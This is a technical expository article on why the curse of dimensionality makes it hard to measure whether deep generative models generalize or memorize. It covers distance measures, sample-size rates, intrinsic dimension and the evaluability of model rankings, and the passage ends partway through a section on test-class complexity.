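# The curse of dimensionality in evaluating the generalization of deep generative models

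## What generalization means for a model that generates data

A deep generative model is a neural network, or several working together, that learns a probability distribution from a finite set of examples and can produce new samples from it. Image generators, large language models and programs that propose new proteins are examples. Such a model generalizes if its learned distribution is close to the one the examples came from, and closer than simply repeating the examples would be. This is hard to establish, mainly because of the curse of dimensionality. For many statistical tasks, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of values that describe each data point, and even a small color photograph takes thousands of values to describe.

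Let p be the true distribution of the data. For photographs of faces, p assigns each possible arrangement of pixels the probability that it occurs as a photograph of a face. Nobody can write p down, but researchers have a finite set of samples from it, which they split into a training set and a held-out set. The learning algorithm uses only the training set to produce a learned distribution, q. Researchers then use the held-out set to check q.

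Samples from q are easier to obtain than samples from p. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) points out that a typical image generator can produce 50 million with a reasonable amount of computation.

### How the main kinds of model produce samples

In *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, Tewari (2025) sorts deep generative models into five families. The families differ in how they turn randomness into data and in whether they provide a likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the model assigns to a given data point.

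- **Autoregressive models**, the family behind virtually all large language models, produce a sequence one element at a time, drawing each element from a distribution that depends on the earlier ones. The product of these conditional probabilities is the exact likelihood of the sequence.
- **Variational autoencoders** draw a vector of random numbers from a simple distribution, and a network called the decoder turns the vector into a data point. Many vectors could have led to the same image, and summing over all of them is intractable, so these models offer only a lower bound on the likelihood.
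- **Normalizing flows** also start from a random vector but pass it through a chain of invertible transformations. One can run an image backward through the chain and compute its exact likelihood.
- **Generative adversarial networks (GANs)** train a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated data from real data. They give no likelihood at all.
- **Diffusion models** start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. A denoiser, a network that estimates a clean data point from a noisy one, guides each step. Training raises a lower bound on the likelihood.

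A measure that needs exact likelihoods therefore leaves out three of the five families. Samples are the only thing that all five provide. The ability to sample is also not always enough to recover the likelihood. Tewari recounts that Kearns and colleagues found a class of distributions that one can efficiently learn to sample from, although no efficient program can compute the probabilities (under a standard assumption of complexity theory). Naor built a class with the opposite property.

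### The contrast with classification

A classifier assigns a label to each input, and its error rate is the share of inputs it labels wrongly. Hardly anyone disputes that this is the right quantity to measure, and a modest held-out set measures it well. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of all photographs. On 10,000 held-out photographs, the standard error of the measured rate is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, regardless of how many pixels each photograph has.

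Generative models have nothing comparable, for two reasons that Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) give in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*. Researchers have not agreed on what to measure, and for some natural candidates, no finite held-out set can reliably show which of two models does better.

The training loss, which the learning algorithm minimizes, doesn't help either. In classification, a network can fit every training example and still do well on new ones. But a generative model with zero training loss typically reproduces its training examples, as Maillard and Goldt (2026) note in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*.

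A kernel density estimator shows why. It places a small Gaussian bump of width σ on each training example and averages the bumps to get its learned distribution. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) uses this estimator as its opening example of overfitting. As σ shrinks toward zero, the likelihood of the training set rises without limit, and the model's samples become copies of the training examples.

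Modern models have the same problem at their optimum. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a finding by Bertrand and colleagues that the training loss for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, has a closed-form minimizer that produces only training samples. They conclude that generalization happens precisely when the network fails to reach this minimizer.

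According to *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), a large enough diffusion model produces mostly noise early in training, then new samples with the right statistics, and finally, if training goes on long enough, copies of individual training examples. A larger training set should postpone that last stage. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence of generalization, and late in training it may be a sign of memorization.

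### Fidelity, coverage and novelty

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) and *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) set nearly the same three goals for a generative model. Fidelity is how closely individual samples resemble real data. Coverage, which both papers call diversity, is how much of the variety of the real data the model reproduces. Novelty means that samples differ from the training examples. Alaa and colleagues call this last goal generalization, but novelty is a safer term because a model can produce novel samples and still learn almost nothing about p.

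Four extreme models pull these goals apart.

| Model | Fidelity | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampler: returns a random training example | Perfect | Only what the training set contains | None |
| Noisy copier: returns a training example with slight noise added | Nearly perfect | Only what the training set contains | In the exact pixel values only |
| One-image model: always returns the same flawless image, which is not in the training set | Perfect | Almost none | Yes |
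| Perfect model: q equals p | Perfect | Complete | Yes |

The resampler is a lookup table, and Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) observed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that such a table generates convincing images if it stores enough of them. Its measured coverage depends on how finely one distinguishes between images. Fifty thousand photographs include cats, trucks and ships in about the right proportions, so the resampler covers every category, but it covers almost none of the full range of possible photographs.

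*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2020) describes the noisy copier as a model that draws a training example x and a random noise vector u, then outputs x + εu, where the constant ε sets the strength of the noise. No output exactly matches a training example, but the model has only as many essentially different outputs as it has stored examples. It would pass a check for exact duplicates, and in experiments with noisy copies, even some trained critics (networks that learn to tell generated data from real data) gave it good scores.

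The one-image model is the extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model produces only a limited variety of samples and leaves out much of the data. GANs are prone to this failure, which is named after the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. Meehan and colleagues use two small examples to show that mode collapse and copying are separate failures. If p is an equal mixture of two Gaussians and q matches one of them exactly, q over-represents a region without copying anything, whereas if q returns random training examples, it copies without over-representing any region.

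A model could meet all three goals and still generate data in the wrong proportions. Suppose half the real pictures in a collection show cats, and a model draws new, convincing pictures of every kind of animal but makes 90% of them cats. Only the requirement that q be close to p rules out such a model.

### Defining memorization and generalization

The perfect model will sometimes produce an image that closely resembles a training example, because real images sometimes resemble each other. Memorization therefore has to mean assigning more probability to training examples or near-copies of them than the perfect model does.

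Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turn this into an exact condition. Take a ball B centered on a training example, that is, all points within some distance of it. A generated sample that falls in B counts as a copy if

q(B) ≥ λ p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ,

where the user chooses λ, a number above 1, and γ, a number between 0 and 1. The model must put at least λ times too much probability in the ball, and the ball must be small in terms of true probability. The share of generated samples that are copies is 1 for the resampler (if p has a finite density) and 0 for the perfect model. The definition has a gap that the paper admits: a model that applies a color filter to its training images moves them far away in pixel space, so it escapes, although anyone who compared the pictures would call them copies.

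Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, use a different definition, based on how much the log-likelihood of a training example drops when the model is retrained without it. A drop of 10 means that the example was about 22,000 times as likely when it was in the training set. For a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, the median score was 97, a factor of roughly 10^42. These images have 3,072 values each, so a factor of about 1.03 per value is enough to produce that score. Because high dimension inflates likelihood ratios in this way, a large score does not by itself show wholesale copying. Van den Burg and Williams also caution that scores are not necessarily comparable between data sets.

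Both definitions apply to individual examples. This is appropriate because, as Van den Burg and Williams stress, a model can memorize in one part of the data space and generalize in another, typically memorizing where training examples are sparse. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a thesis on energy-based models and associative memory, similarly treats memorization and generalization as local properties that can coexist in one model. The question of whether a whole model has memorized therefore seldom has a yes-or-no answer.

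Generalization, by contrast, concerns the whole distribution. Gulrajani and colleagues give the cleanest test. Let p_train be the distribution that puts equal probability on each training example, which is exactly the resampler, and let D be some measure of the distance between distributions. A model outperforms memorization under D if

D(p, q) < D(p, p_train).

Thanh-Tung and Tran similarly require a generalizing model to produce more distinct data points from p than a memorizer could. This requirement is weak, since a model may outperform the resampler and still be far from p. It also leaves open the choice of D, which strongly affects the result.

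### Four ways to measure the distance between distributions

The **KL divergence** (short for Kullback-Leibler) is the average log ratio of true to model probability, taken over true data:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric in p and q.

The **total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event A:

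TV(p, q) = max over A of |p(A) − q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same thing.

Suppose there are only three possible pictures: a cat, a dog and a fox. Their true probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model has learned 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The total variation distance is ½ (0 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.5 log(0.5/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.49) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.01) = 0 − 0.081 + 0.230 = 0.149.

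If the model instead assigns probability 0 to foxes and 0.5 to dogs, the total variation distance rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, but the KL divergence becomes infinite. A single rare outcome can determine the KL divergence, and a finite held-out set may not contain that outcome.

Neither quantity takes account of how similar two pictures are. The **Wasserstein distance** does. It is the least average distance that one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

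W(p, q) = min over pairings of the average of ‖x − y‖,

where a pairing matches draws x from p with draws y from q. In the original example, the cheapest plan moves 0.09 of probability from fox to dog. If those two pictures lie 10 units apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.9, and if they lie 1 unit apart, it is 0.09.

An **integral probability metric** is the largest difference in average value between two distributions over a chosen class F of test functions:

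D_F(p, q) = max over f in F of |average of f under p − average of f under q|.

A test function assigns a number to each data point, such as the brightness of an image. If F contains every function with values 0 and 1, the result is the total variation distance. If F contains every function that changes by no more than the distance between its inputs, the result is the Wasserstein distance. A small class distinguishes fewer distributions. For example, if brightness is the only test function, two distributions with equal average brightness are at distance zero, even if their images show different things.

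The choice among these distances changes which model scores best. Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. Minimizing the KL divergence gave a broad Gaussian that covered all of the data but also much empty space between the clusters. Minimizing either the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) or the maximum mean discrepancy (an integral probability metric with smooth test functions) gave a narrow Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and missed the rest. When no model in the family can match p exactly, minimizing KL puts coverage ahead of fidelity, while minimizing either of the other two tends to do the reverse. Maillard and Goldt argue that generalization itself splits into at least two objectives, each tied to a different distance.

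### Dimension and feature space

The ambient dimension of a data set is the number of values that describe one data point. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so the data set's ambient dimension is 3,072.

Real images fill only a tiny part of that space. Photographs of one rigid object on a turntable under a lamp of adjustable brightness have 3,072 values each, but the angle and the brightness determine all of them. The intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data actually vary, is 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make this precise using a property that many distributions have. In a small enough ball around a data point, the probability is proportional to the radius raised to some power k, and k usually equals the intrinsic dimension. Halving the radius reduces the probability in the ball to a quarter of its value when k is 2 and to about a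 millionth when k is 20. An evaluation would therefore need far fewer samples if the number required depended on the intrinsic dimension rather than the ambient one.

Distances between raw pixel values are also a poor guide to what people regard as similar. Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by a few pixels and looked for the closest training image. In their examples, a shift of two pixels, which hardly changes the picture, was enough to change which training image was nearest. Many scores therefore work in a feature space, which consists of the vectors a pretrained network assigns to data points. Common networks for images are Inception-v3, an image classifier, and the more recent DINOv2. Jiralerspong and colleagues expect distances in this space to be more meaningful, but note that it is still high-dimensional. Such scores also miss any differences between images that the network's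 features don't capture.

### The question of measurement

If p were known, the four models would be easy to tell apart. Suppose there are 10^50 possible images, a rough figure from Gulrajani and colleagues, and for simplicity that all are equally likely. The resampler puts all its probability on 50,000 of them, so its total variation distance from p is 1 to more than forty decimal places, while the perfect model's is 0.

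The difference disappears when a held-out set replaces p. Ten thousand held-out images will almost certainly share no image with the resampler's output or with 50 million samples from the perfect model. The total variation distance, computed directly between the held-out images and a model's samples, is therefore 1 for both models.

A usable measure therefore has to treat some different images as alike, whether through a distance, a class of test functions or a feature space. But the training examples are also draws from p, so they resemble held-out images as much as fresh real images do. Someone who has not seen the training set cannot statistically distinguish the resampler's output from new real data until an image repeats, which takes a few hundred draws on average with 50,000 stored images. Adding slight noise to each copy hides even these repeats. The remaining problem is to find a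 measurable quantity that separates the perfect model from both the resampler and the noisy copier.

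## How the number of samples needed grows with dimension

A measure that treats nearby images as alike works only if the sample contains images that are near each other. In high dimensions, random points are almost never near each other, even in a large sample.

### Distances between random points

Let x and y be two independent points in d dimensions whose coordinates are all standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each difference between matching coordinates is then Gaussian with variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance adds up d of these squares, which gives it a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). For large d this spread is small next to the mean, and taking the square root divides it by about 2√(2d). Therefore

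‖x − y‖ ≈ √(2d), with a standard deviation of about √(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1.

The typical distance between two points grows with the dimension, while the spread of these distances stays at about 1. At d = 3,072, the ambient dimension of CIFAR-10, the typical distance is 78, and nearly all pairs are between 75 and 82 apart. From a typical point, the nearest of a million others is about 74 away and the farthest about 83. In two dimensions, the nearest would be a few thousandths away. At d = 3,072, increasing the data from 50,000 points to 50 million barely reduces the distance to the nearest one, from about 75 to about 74.

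As a result, a model that always returns the same gray image has a smaller Wasserstein distance from p than a resampler with a million genuine examples. Turning the resampler's output into p means moving probability from the stored examples to everywhere else that p puts it, so the resampler's distance from p is at least the average distance from a new point to its nearest stored example. With a million stored examples, that is about 74. The gray image is the all-zero point, which is the mean of p, and a model that always returns it is at a distance of only about √3,072, or 55. This model therefore passes the test of Gulrajani and colleagues for outperforming memorization.

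Real images are less extreme than the Gaussian case because neighboring pixels tend to have similar values. But the Gaussian case explains why a distance that works well in two or three dimensions can be nearly useless in thousands.

### How slowly a sample approaches its distribution

Suppose p is spread over the unit cube in d dimensions, and let p_n put probability 1/n on each of n samples from it. As n grows, p_n approaches p, and the Wasserstein distance between them goes to zero. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit Dudley with finding the speed in the 1960s. For d above 2,

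W(p, p_n) ≈ C n^(−1/d),

where C does not depend on n. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) gives bounds that hold for finite samples in any dimension, so the slow rate is not just a feature of the limit.

Increasing the number of samples a millionfold multiplies the distance by 0.25 at d = 10 and by 0.996 at d = 3,072. Halving the distance takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much at d = 10 and about 10^925 times as much at d = 3,072. In one dimension, where the rate is n^(−1/2), halving it takes four times as much data.

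The number of samples needed grows with the dimension d because n points cannot cover a high-dimensional space. Suppose each sample is surrounded by a ball of radius r. The volume of a ball is proportional to r^d, so the n balls together fill a share of the cube that is at most proportional to n r^d. If r is chosen to make this upper bound one half, r is proportional to n^(−1/d). If p is uniform, at least half of its probability then lies outside every ball and must be moved at least r to reach a sample. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least r/2.

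This argument does not depend on the points being random. Weed and Bach point out that the bound holds for any distribution concentrated on n points. Even someone who knew p and could pick the n most representative images would improve on random draws by only a constant factor.

A second argument shows that random samples reach this rate. It divides the cube into increasingly fine cells and, at each stage, moves probability between cells until p's probability in each cell matches the fraction of samples there. With N cells, the total mismatch is on average at most about √(N/n), so coarse cells need little correction. The process stops when there are about as many cells as samples. Each cell is then about n^(−1/d) wide, so any probability still to be moved travels only about that far. For d above 2, the finest stages account for most of the total movement, measured as probability times distance.

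Cutting each side of the cube into ten parts gives 10 billion cells at d = 10, so a million samples occupy at most one in 10,000 of them. Dahal, Havrilla and colleagues (2023), in *On Deep Generative Models for Approximation and Estimation of Distributions on Manifolds*, do the same arithmetic for CIFAR-10 and find that learning its distribution to an accuracy of 0.1 would take roughly 10^3072 samples. Yet GANs have learned to generate such images from tens of thousands of samples.

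### Copying does as well as learning in the worst case

The resampler's learned distribution is exactly p_n, so n^(−1/d) is also the rate at which memorization improves with more data. One would hope that a real learning method does better, perhaps by smoothing the training set. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, proved that no method can do so for every p. For each method, take the distribution on the unit cube that it handles worst. Even for the method with the best worst case, the expected Wasserstein distance is at least

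c n^(−1/d),

where c does not depend on n.

For intuition, suppose that about n points are spread as far apart as possible in the cube, so that neighbors are about n^(−1/d) apart. Suppose also that p puts somewhat more than average probability on half of these points and somewhat less on the other half. A training set of n samples hits each point about once, too few times to show which half it belongs to. Any method will therefore assign a fixed share of the points to the wrong half, and correcting these mistakes means moving probability at least the distance between neighbors.

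The resampler achieves this rate, so in the worst case no learning method has a better rate than copying the training set. Methods with the same rate can still differ by a constant factor, as the gray-image example suggests.

The worst cases are rough, speckled distributions. Real data may be smoother, which helps, but not enough by itself. *Generalization and Memorization* (Yang and E, 2021) cites an error of order n^(−4/(d+4)) for a kernel density estimator, which puts a small bump on each training example. Halving that error still takes about 10^231 times as much data at d = 3,072.

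*Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (Yang and E, 2021) defends the Wasserstein distance as a test of generalization. (It uses a version based on squared distances, which has the same problem with dimension.) If p belongs to a restricted class that some method can learn quickly, that method's distance from p falls faster than the resampler's, which still falls like n^(−1/d). A low distance would then be good evidence against memorization.

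This holds for the true distance from p, but an evaluator can only measure the distance to held-out images. On average, n stored examples are as far from the held-out images as n fresh samples from the perfect model, so an evaluator cannot detect copying from the measured distance.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A smaller class of test functions avoids the slow rate. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

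k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD compares similarity within each distribution to similarity across them:

MMD²(p, q) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from p, and y and y′ from q. With this kernel, the result is zero only if p equals q.

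Each term in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so the estimation error falls like 1/√n in any dimension, where n is the number of samples. A hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth, whether each sample is a 10-value record or a photograph. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common score for image generators, is an MMD computed in a feature space.

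Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that a small estimation error does not guarantee that one can detect a difference, because the MMD itself may shrink as the dimension grows. For example, if two Gaussians have unit variance in every direction and their means differ by 1 along a single coordinate, their KL divergence is 0.5 whatever the dimension. But with γ² = 2d, which keeps the bandwidth near the typical distance between points, the squared MMD falls from 0.033 at d = 10 to 0.00012 at d = 3,072. The shift adds only 1 to an average squared distance of 2d, so the kernel values hardly change.

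Earlier experiments had given mixed results because researchers chose different shifts. Gretton and colleagues, who introduced the test, moved the mean by 1 in every coordinate in one experiment, and the test's power (the probability that it detects a difference that exists) hardly fell with dimension. In another paper they moved the mean in only one coordinate, and power fell fast. Reddi and colleagues argue that the first comparison is unfair because each added coordinate increases the KL divergence and makes the problem easier. They propose holding the KL divergence constant.

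Under that rule, power fell with dimension for Gaussian data at every bandwidth the researchers tried, from far below the median distance between points (the usual choice) to far above it. Power also fell for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, although bandwidths larger than the median gave higher power there. They supported the pattern with simulations and partial theory and left a full proof to later work.

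The decline is much milder than for the Wasserstein distance. In the single-shift example, the squared MMD shrinks like 1/d, while its random variation when p equals q shrinks like 1/(n√d). The number of samples needed to detect the shift therefore grows only like √d, and several hundred from each distribution should be enough at d = 3,072. Subtler differences can be much harder to detect. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a related test of whether two random vectors depend on each other, which in high dimensions does no better than chance when the dependence is nonlinear and the individual coordinates are uncorrelated.

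A more serious problem with using the MMD to evaluate generative models is that it penalizes copying very little. The average squared MMD between p and n stored examples is (1 − average k)/n, or about 0.000013 in the Gaussian example with 50,000 stored examples. A model that is perfect except for shifting one of the 3,072 coordinates by one standard deviation gets 0.00012, about ten times the resampler's value. The MMD is easy to estimate because it is insensitive to fine detail, but the difference between p and a large training set is mostly fine detail.

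### Does low intrinsic dimension solve the problem?

One objection is that images do not fill their 3,072-dimensional space. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments for the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data often lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. The arguments include that randomly chosen pixels almost never form a natural image, that one can deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image, that images compress well, and that generators can produce them from short random vectors.

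The theory supports part of the objection. The covering argument depends on how many balls of small radius r it takes to cover the data. If the data lie on a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension d inside a larger space, that number grows like (1/r)^d. Weed and Bach prove rates that depend on this intrinsic dimension. They also show that the Wasserstein distance can fall quickly at first and slowly later. If the data form m tight clusters, the distance falls at least as fast as a multiple of √(m/n) until it is about as small as the clusters, and then falls at the slow rate. A sample can therefore be large enough to represent the broad categories in a data set well but still far too small to capture the variation within them.

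Dahal and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks. From a suitable class of networks that transform uniform random numbers into data, they choose the generator whose distribution has the smallest Wasserstein distance to the training set. If p lies on a d-dimensional surface and its density there is neither too high nor too low anywhere, the expected distance between the generator's distribution and p is at most a constant times n^(−1/(d+δ)), for any δ above 0. The ambient dimension does not appear in the exponent.

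But the resampler benefits just as much. Singh and Póczos note that the training set converges at the faster rate even when the surface is unknown. The rate that Dahal and colleagues guarantee is very slightly slower than the resampler's n^(−1/d). Their result shows that the network eventually learns p, but it gives no reason to think that the network does better than memorizing.

How much faster the rate gets depends on the intrinsic dimension of real images. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from distances between neighbors. Because the probability in a small ball grows like the radius to the power d, the second, third and tenth neighbors are almost as close as the first when d is high. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate at that point is

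d̂ = 1 / [average of log(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1].

They averaged the inverse of this estimate over the data set and inverted the result. The table gives their estimates for k from 3 to 20 and what those dimensions would imply for the Wasserstein distance.

| Data set | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Factor after a million samples | Extra data needed to halve the distance |
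|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 0.35 to 0.59 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 67 million to 9 trillion times |

At an intrinsic dimension of 30, which is near the low end for ImageNet, a million samples still give a factor of only 0.63, and halving the distance would take about a billion times as much data. Low intrinsic dimension greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but that number is still impractically large for all but the simplest images.

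The estimates are uncertain. Changing k alone can roughly double the estimate for CIFAR-10. To check the method, Pope and colleagues generated dog pictures with a GAN while letting only 10 of its 128 random inputs vary, so the intrinsic dimension could be at most 10. The estimates came out near 10. At much higher dimensions, however, the formula can give estimates that are far too low, because even the nearest neighbors are no longer close. By a rough calculation, it would give an estimate below 500 for a million points from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models*, say that the intrinsic dimension is almost never known and call estimating it an almost insurmountable problem. Still, according to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, studies with different estimators all find that images have an intrinsic dimension orders of magnitude below the ambient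 one.

### Learners that assume the right structure

The worst-case bounds apply to methods that must work for any distribution on the cube or surface. A method that assumes the distribution belongs to a narrower class can need far less data.

In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study diffusion models under such an assumption, that the data come from a mixture of K low-rank Gaussians, each spread over its own flat d-dimensional subspace. For the proofs, they also assume that the subspaces are at right angles to each other, that the components are equally common, and that each component is centered at zero with the same variance in every direction of its subspace. The denoiser has a matching form, with one linear projection per subspace.

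With a single component, training this denoiser amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the flat subspace that captures the most variance. Without noise, d training examples are enough, because d random vectors in a d-dimensional subspace determine it. Under these assumptions, the subspace also determines the whole distribution. With fewer than d examples, some solutions minimize the training loss but get the subspace wrong. With K > 1 components, training amounts to sorting the examples into subspaces and fitting each one. The number of examples needed still grows linearly with d (up to logarithms), but the guarantee also includes a factor of K⁶.

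The large contrast with 2^d depends on the assumptions. To test how well these assumptions fit real images, Wang and colleagues compared images from their simplified denoiser with images that a standard network generated from the same noise. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 31.3, compared with 33.6 for a single ordinary Gaussian. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the distances were 35.8 and 36.8. The mixture captured the overall layout of these images but missed fine detail.

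They also trained standard diffusion models on four image collections with estimated intrinsic dimensions from 10.8 to 16.7. As the training set grew, the models stopped reproducing training images, and this happened at about the same ratio of training examples to intrinsic dimension in each collection. This supports the linear relationship, but only over a narrow range of dimensions. The result also relies on a measure of novelty. A model counted as generalizing if at least 95% of its images were sufficiently different from every training image, so the one-image model would pass.

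A learner can also make the more general assumption of smoothness and stop training early. Yang and E analyze a simplified GAN whose training loss is a squared MMD. If the true density differs from the starting density by a function that is smooth in a suitable sense, the Wasserstein error at the best stopping time is at most of order √d (log d / n)^(1/6). Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data in any dimension. If training continues, the model converges to the training set. The MMD's insensitivity to fine detail helps here, because the loss barely distinguishes p from the training set and so does little to drive memorization at first.

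These theorems concern simplified models. Researchers can study real networks by observing which distributions they learn when many fit the data equally well. The assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some of these distributions over others are called its inductive bias. To measure this bias, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, used artificial images in which they controlled every relevant feature. They trained GANs and variational autoencoders on 100,000 to a million images whose controlled features took at most 500 combinations of values. With that much data, the distribution of these features in the training set is almost exactly the true one, so any systematic departure from it in a model's output must come from the learning method.

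The departures were large and consistent. Models trained only on images with six dots generated images with four to nine dots. Models trained on circles that were either 30% or 40% red most often produced circles that were about 35% red, a value absent from the training data. When the two training values were 30% and 90%, the generated circles stayed near one value or the other.

In another experiment, each image showed three handwritten digits, and the training set contained between 10 and 160 of the 1,000 possible combinations. When the training set had only 10 or 20 combinations, the models reproduced those almost exactly. With around 100 or more, they still produced nearly all the training combinations but also many new ones. On a similar task with colored circles, the results were almost the same for networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters, and for training sets half or twice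 the original size.

The new combinations count as generalization if all 1,000 are possible under p, and as mistakes if only those in the training set are. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an object that comes only in certain colors, for which inventing new colors would be wrong. In their experiments, the researchers knew which combinations were possible because they had designed the data. They could not have learned this from the training data alone, and natural images have far too many possible combinations for a held-out set to include them all.

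### Why verifying is harder than learning

If a network's design happens to favor the kind of structure that images have, a modest training set may be enough to bring q close to p, even if no one has justified assuming that structure. An evaluator who wants to find out whether this happened cannot simply make the same assumption, because if it were wrong, a model built on it would still pass.

Suppose the intrinsic dimension is 30 and a diffusion model has learned p perfectly. If an evaluator computes the Wasserstein distance between a million held-out images and a million generated ones, the result is far from zero, because two independent samples of this size from the same distribution are still far apart. The learner cannot reduce this distance. Only more data can, and halving the distance takes about a billion times as many images.

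An evaluator can answer narrower questions reliably. For example, counting the cats in 1,000 generated animal pictures would expose the earlier model that makes 90% of them cats when the true share is 50%. The estimated share would have a standard error of about one percentage point in any dimension. But such a count is little help in detecting copying, since the resampler also gets these proportions about right. Ranking two models can also be easier than estimating how far either one is from p.

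## Which measures can rank two models from a finite test set

Aiyer and colleagues worked out when a finite held-out set is enough to rank two models. Their framework assumes that the evaluator knows the exact probabilities each model assigns, can draw unlimited samples from both models, and has unlimited computing power. The only limit is the amount of real data, so where they prove that ranking is impossible, more computation cannot help.

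### Estimating a distance and ranking by it

Let D(p, q) be some measure of how far a model is from p. The evaluator picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, then collects held-out points. Aiyer and colleagues define three levels of success, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- D is **estimable** if the evaluator can compute a number within ε of D(p, q).
- D is **strongly evaluable** if, given any two models, the evaluator can choose one such that D(p, chosen) ≤ D(p, other) + ε.
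- D is **weakly evaluable** with factor c if the evaluator can ensure that D(p, chosen) ≤ c × D(p, other) + ε.

The size of the held-out set may depend on ε and δ but not on p or the models, because the evaluator has to choose it without knowing p.

Suppose c is 3 and ε is 0.01. If two models are at distances 0.10 and 0.25, the evaluator may choose either one, because 0.25 is less than 3 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.31. If the distances are 0.10 and 0.40, only the first model is acceptable. An evaluator who can estimate both distances can also rank the models, so every estimable measure is strongly evaluable. Whether every strongly evaluable measure is also estimable is an open question.

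The simplest measures compare a single average. If the test function has bounded values, as in the count of cats, a finite test set is enough to estimate the measure in any dimension. With unbounded values, even weak ranking can be impossible. Suppose two language models are identical except that one writes a 10-billion-word document once in a million documents. This raises its average length by 10,000 words, but even if the real data match that model, 10,000 held-out documents have only a 1% chance of including one that long. If the real data match one of the two models, the evaluator will therefore usually have to guess which.

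### Test classes of finite complexity

An integral probability metric takes the largest difference between the model and the held-out set over a class of tests, and with enough tests some will show a large difference by chance. A class containing every yes-or-no question includes "Is this image in the held-out set?", which makes even a perfect model's measured distance close to 1.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how serious this problem is. It is the largest number of points on which a class of yes-or-no tests can produce every combination of answers. The tests "Is the average brightness above t?", one for each threshold t, have VC dimension 1. Some thresholds give yes for a single image and others give no, but no threshold gives yes for the darker of two images and no for the brighter. The tests "Is the average brightness between a and b?" have VC dimension 2, because no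 interval contains the darkest and brightest of three images but leaves out the middle one. The class of all yes-or-no tests can produce every combination on any set of images, so its VC dimension is the number of possible images.

A low VC dimension leaves few ways for chance to mislead. Brightness thresholds can divide 10,000 images in at most 10,001 ways, out of 2^10,000 conceivable ones. By a standard inequality, the measured share of images above t is then within 0.014 of the true share for every t at once, with 95% probability, regardless of how many pixels the images have. For a class with VC dimension d, a held-out set of order

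(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to estimate the integral probability metric. Critics of a fixed, limited size fall under this result, at least for common network designs.

For test functions that take any value between 0 and 1, the corresponding quantity is the fat-shattering dimension. At scale γ, it is the largest number of points at which functions in the class can produce every combination of high and low values, with the high and low values at least γ apart at each point. For example, if the functions depend only on brightness and change no faster than brightness does, the points must be at least 0.1 apart at γ = 0.1, so at most 11 fit between brightness 0 and 1.

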